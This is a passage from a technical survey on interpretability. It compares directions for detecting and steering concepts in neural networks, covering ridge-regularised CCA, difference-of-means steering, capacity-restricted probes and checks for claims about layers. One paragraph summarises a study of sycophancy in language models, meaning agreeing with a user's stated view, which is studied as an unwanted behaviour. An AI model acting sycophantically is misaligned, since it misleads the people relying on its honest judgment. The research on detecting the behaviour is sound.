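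Medical imaging offers a practical example of the opposite case, where a property is readable but apparently unused. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) studies a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Although the network was not trained to identify the scanner, a linear classifier trained on its last layer could distinguish scanners with a score of 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers worry about this because a network that relies on the scanner may fail at another hospital.

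To check for such reliance, the paper compares the network's weights for each body part with the weights that best identify each scanner. The cosines between them were close to zero, within the range for unrelated tasks. They stayed low in a second network that was also trained to identify the scanner. When the training images of each body part came mostly from one scanner, the cosines increased, so the method can detect at least a strong shortcut.

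This suggests that the original network ignores the scanner, but doesn't prove it. Two perpendicular weight vectors can still give correlated outputs if the activations are correlated. For example, h₁ and h₂ have perpendicular weight vectors but a correlation of 0.89 within each class, because they share most of their noise. A stronger test would be to change the scanner information in the layer and check whether the network's answers change.

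### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Adding a vector to a layer's activations while a language model runs, which researchers call steering, can make the model's output more positive or more truthful. Many researchers steer along the same direction they use to detect a concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether one direction is best for both jobs. They compared the directions

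w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept and Σ_W is the covariance within the two groups. Apart from its length, w_λ is the direction that ridge-regularised CCA finds for a binary label. As λ grows, it turns into the plain difference of means.

They had fewer examples than activations, so Σ_W had no inverse and they couldn't compute the exact CCA direction at λ = 0. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per activation within a group, and tried values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ.

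The experiments used two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and one middle layer in each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). A stronger push along any direction has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

Detection was best near λ = τ, where a random example with the concept scored higher than a random one without it 96–98% of the time. With the difference of means, this fell to 60–89%. Steering was strongest at much larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. In a wider check of ten layers per model, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

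In the main experiment, the texts used for detection differed from the prompts used for steering, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated it with matching texts. The table gives the effect of steering along the direction at λ = τ as a share of the effect of steering along the difference of means.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
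| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The best directions for detection and steering still differed in all six cases after the texts were changed, but the size of the penalty clearly depends on the setup. Gemma's 130% is mostly due to a weaker difference of means, whose effect on truthfulness fell to about a third of its earlier value. For sentiment with matching texts, detection was best at 3τ or more, so the table probably understates how well the best detectors steer. With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% better than the difference of means. With matching texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

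The example with h₁ and h₂ shows why detection and steering can need different directions. The class changes only h₁, so the difference of means points along h₁, while the best detector is h₁ − h₂. If the rest of the network uses only h₁, a step of length 1 along the difference of means changes its input by 1, while a step of the same length along the detector changes it by only 0.71. If the rest of the network computes h₁ − h₂, these steps change h₁ − h₂ by 1 and 1.41 respectively, so the detector is the better direction for steering.

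In the language models, the first case seems closer to the truth. Sadeghi and Becker made a simple prediction by assuming that only the part of the push along the difference of means affects behaviour. This correlated with the measured steering curves at between 0.91 and 1.00. The prediction underestimated the effect in Gemma and the gain from intermediate directions for sentiment, so other parts of the push must matter too.

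These results count against steering with the weights a, which are meant for reading, but not against canonical truncation itself. For a binary label, the direction Σ_X a, which puts a canonical projection back into the layer, is exactly the difference of means.

The same distinction matters when we compare networks. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models' activations on neutral text and used them to carry directions from one model to another. The carried detectors kept 81–91% of the receiving model's above-chance detection score. The carried differences of means had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own, and this share was smaller than the detector's in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two percentages measure different things, and the comparisons involve only three models, so this is a tendency, not a firm result. It suggests that high canonical correlations between two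 models would be better evidence of what we can read from both than of how to change their behaviour.

### Probes confined to directions that affect the output

A detector may fail at steering because it points partly along directions that the later layers ignore. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure this directly. They represent a concept by a set of words and ask how much a small step v in a layer's activations changes the total probability of those words as the next word. To a first approximation, the change is

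σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

J is the matrix of derivatives of the word scores with respect to the activations, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the word scores. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 if q is one half and about 0.03 if q is one in a thousand, so a concept that fits the context poorly is hard to promote. The third, alignment, is high if the step raises the scores of the concept's words relative to those of other likely words.

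Shafran and Geva tested how capacity, responsiveness and alignment affect steering for 50 concepts in four language models. Capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, about 1% of the layer's dimensions. Steering was 84% less effective when only capacity was low than when all three factors were high. Low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95%, and low alignment could make steering suppress the concept.

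The 23 to 47 directions differ from one context to another, so summarising the layer across many contexts may take far more. Capacity also does not measure how much the activations vary. If they barely vary along a sensitive direction, replacing their projection onto it with the average changes almost nothing, so a functional summary needs directions along which the activations vary and which affect the output.

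They then used capacity to improve probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged the capacity matrices over many contexts, kept the 128 most influential directions, and trained a linear probe restricted to their span. The table shows the median improvement in steering over an ordinary probe, measured by a score that combines concept expression and fluency.

| Model | Improvement in steering |
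|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 118% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 57% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 17% |

Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Directions that affect the output therefore contain most of the information that makes these concepts detectable, and the ordinary probe gained its last few percentage points of accuracy partly from directions that have little effect on the output.

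However, the improved probes often steered only about as well as the difference of means, which needs no derivatives. Sadeghi and Becker found that strong regularisation also improves a detector's steering. Testing a probe confined to the 128 leading principal components would help to separate the gain due to causal influence from the gain due to limiting the probe to fewer directions.

### Canonical correlations with outside properties

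Many studies use CCA only to find where in a network a known property is represented. Pasad's thesis compares each layer of several speech models with phones, words, the sound spectrum, pronunciation, part of speech and meaning. It also compares CCA with other measures, including CKA and linear classifiers, and checks the scores of different layers against performance on tasks such as speech recognition.

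If a property has a higher correlation with one layer than with another, it is easier to read linearly from the first. Chance correlation depends on the number of dimensions, so this comparison is fair only between layers of the same width on the same inputs. Comparing correlations for different properties, such as phones and words, is riskier.

If layers with high scores also work well for speech recognition, the scores are useful for choosing a layer. But the speech recognition results measure what a newly trained model can do with the layer, so they don't show how the original network uses it.

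Raghu and colleagues chose a target closer to the network's own computation. They measured how strongly each layer of an image classifier correlated with the classifier's final score for each of five classes. The correlation rose earlier in the network for fire trucks than for the four dog breeds, and visually similar breeds had almost the same curves. These results show how early a linear reader could predict the score but, as the toy layer makes clear, not that the later layers compute it from the same directions.

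Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, study two unwanted behaviours, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view) and getting stuck in repetition, in 23 language models from four families. In each model, they train a classifier to select a small set of neurons that predict the behaviour, then find the main directions in which these neurons vary. They use CCA to align these directions between models on matched examples. They report that the directions partly align across families, more consistently for the neurons' contributions to their layer's output than for their activations.

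The shared label alone would produce some of this agreement. Suppose one coordinate in each of two models has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and the two coordinates are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.81, even if the models produce the behaviour in entirely different ways. Choosing neurons that predict the label makes such coordinates likely. We could check for this by running CCA separately on examples with and without the behaviour. A binary label can account for only one mode, so any further strong modes must reflect something else the matched examples share, such as their topic or length.

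Wang and colleagues also track the directions while they train the models further. They conclude that training on example answers changes the directions, while training with rewards mostly changes how the model uses them. CCA can help establish that two sets of directions match, but showing how a model uses them requires interventions.

### What a claim about a layer needs

Someone who claims that k directions capture a layer should first say whether this is about information, readability or function. For information and readability, the evidence is performance on held-out inputs, compared with shuffled data and with the same probe on the full layer. A functional claim needs more:

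1. **Other summaries of the same size.** The comparison should include random directions, the leading principal components and, before a linear output layer, the directions that its weights define. If nine principal components do as well as nine canonical directions, CCA has added nothing.
2. **A measure that can detect damage.** Accuracy on ten classes can stay the same while the probabilities change a lot. It is better to measure how far the outputs move from those of the intact network, and to report rare or unusual inputs separately.
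3. **Removal as well as retention.** Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the next layer uses the sign of their sum. The network works if we keep either neuron and average out the other, so passing the test doesn't show that the discarded neuron was unused. Removing both would reveal what they do together.
4. **Changes to the values.** Swapping in the k numbers from another input, as in the *MIB* benchmark, should change the output as they predict. Keeping the numbers and replacing everything else should leave it nearly unchanged.
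5. **A stated method of reconstruction.** The report should say how the k numbers became a full activation vector. It should also say whether anyone retrained the later layers, because retrained layers may learn to use information that the original network ignored.
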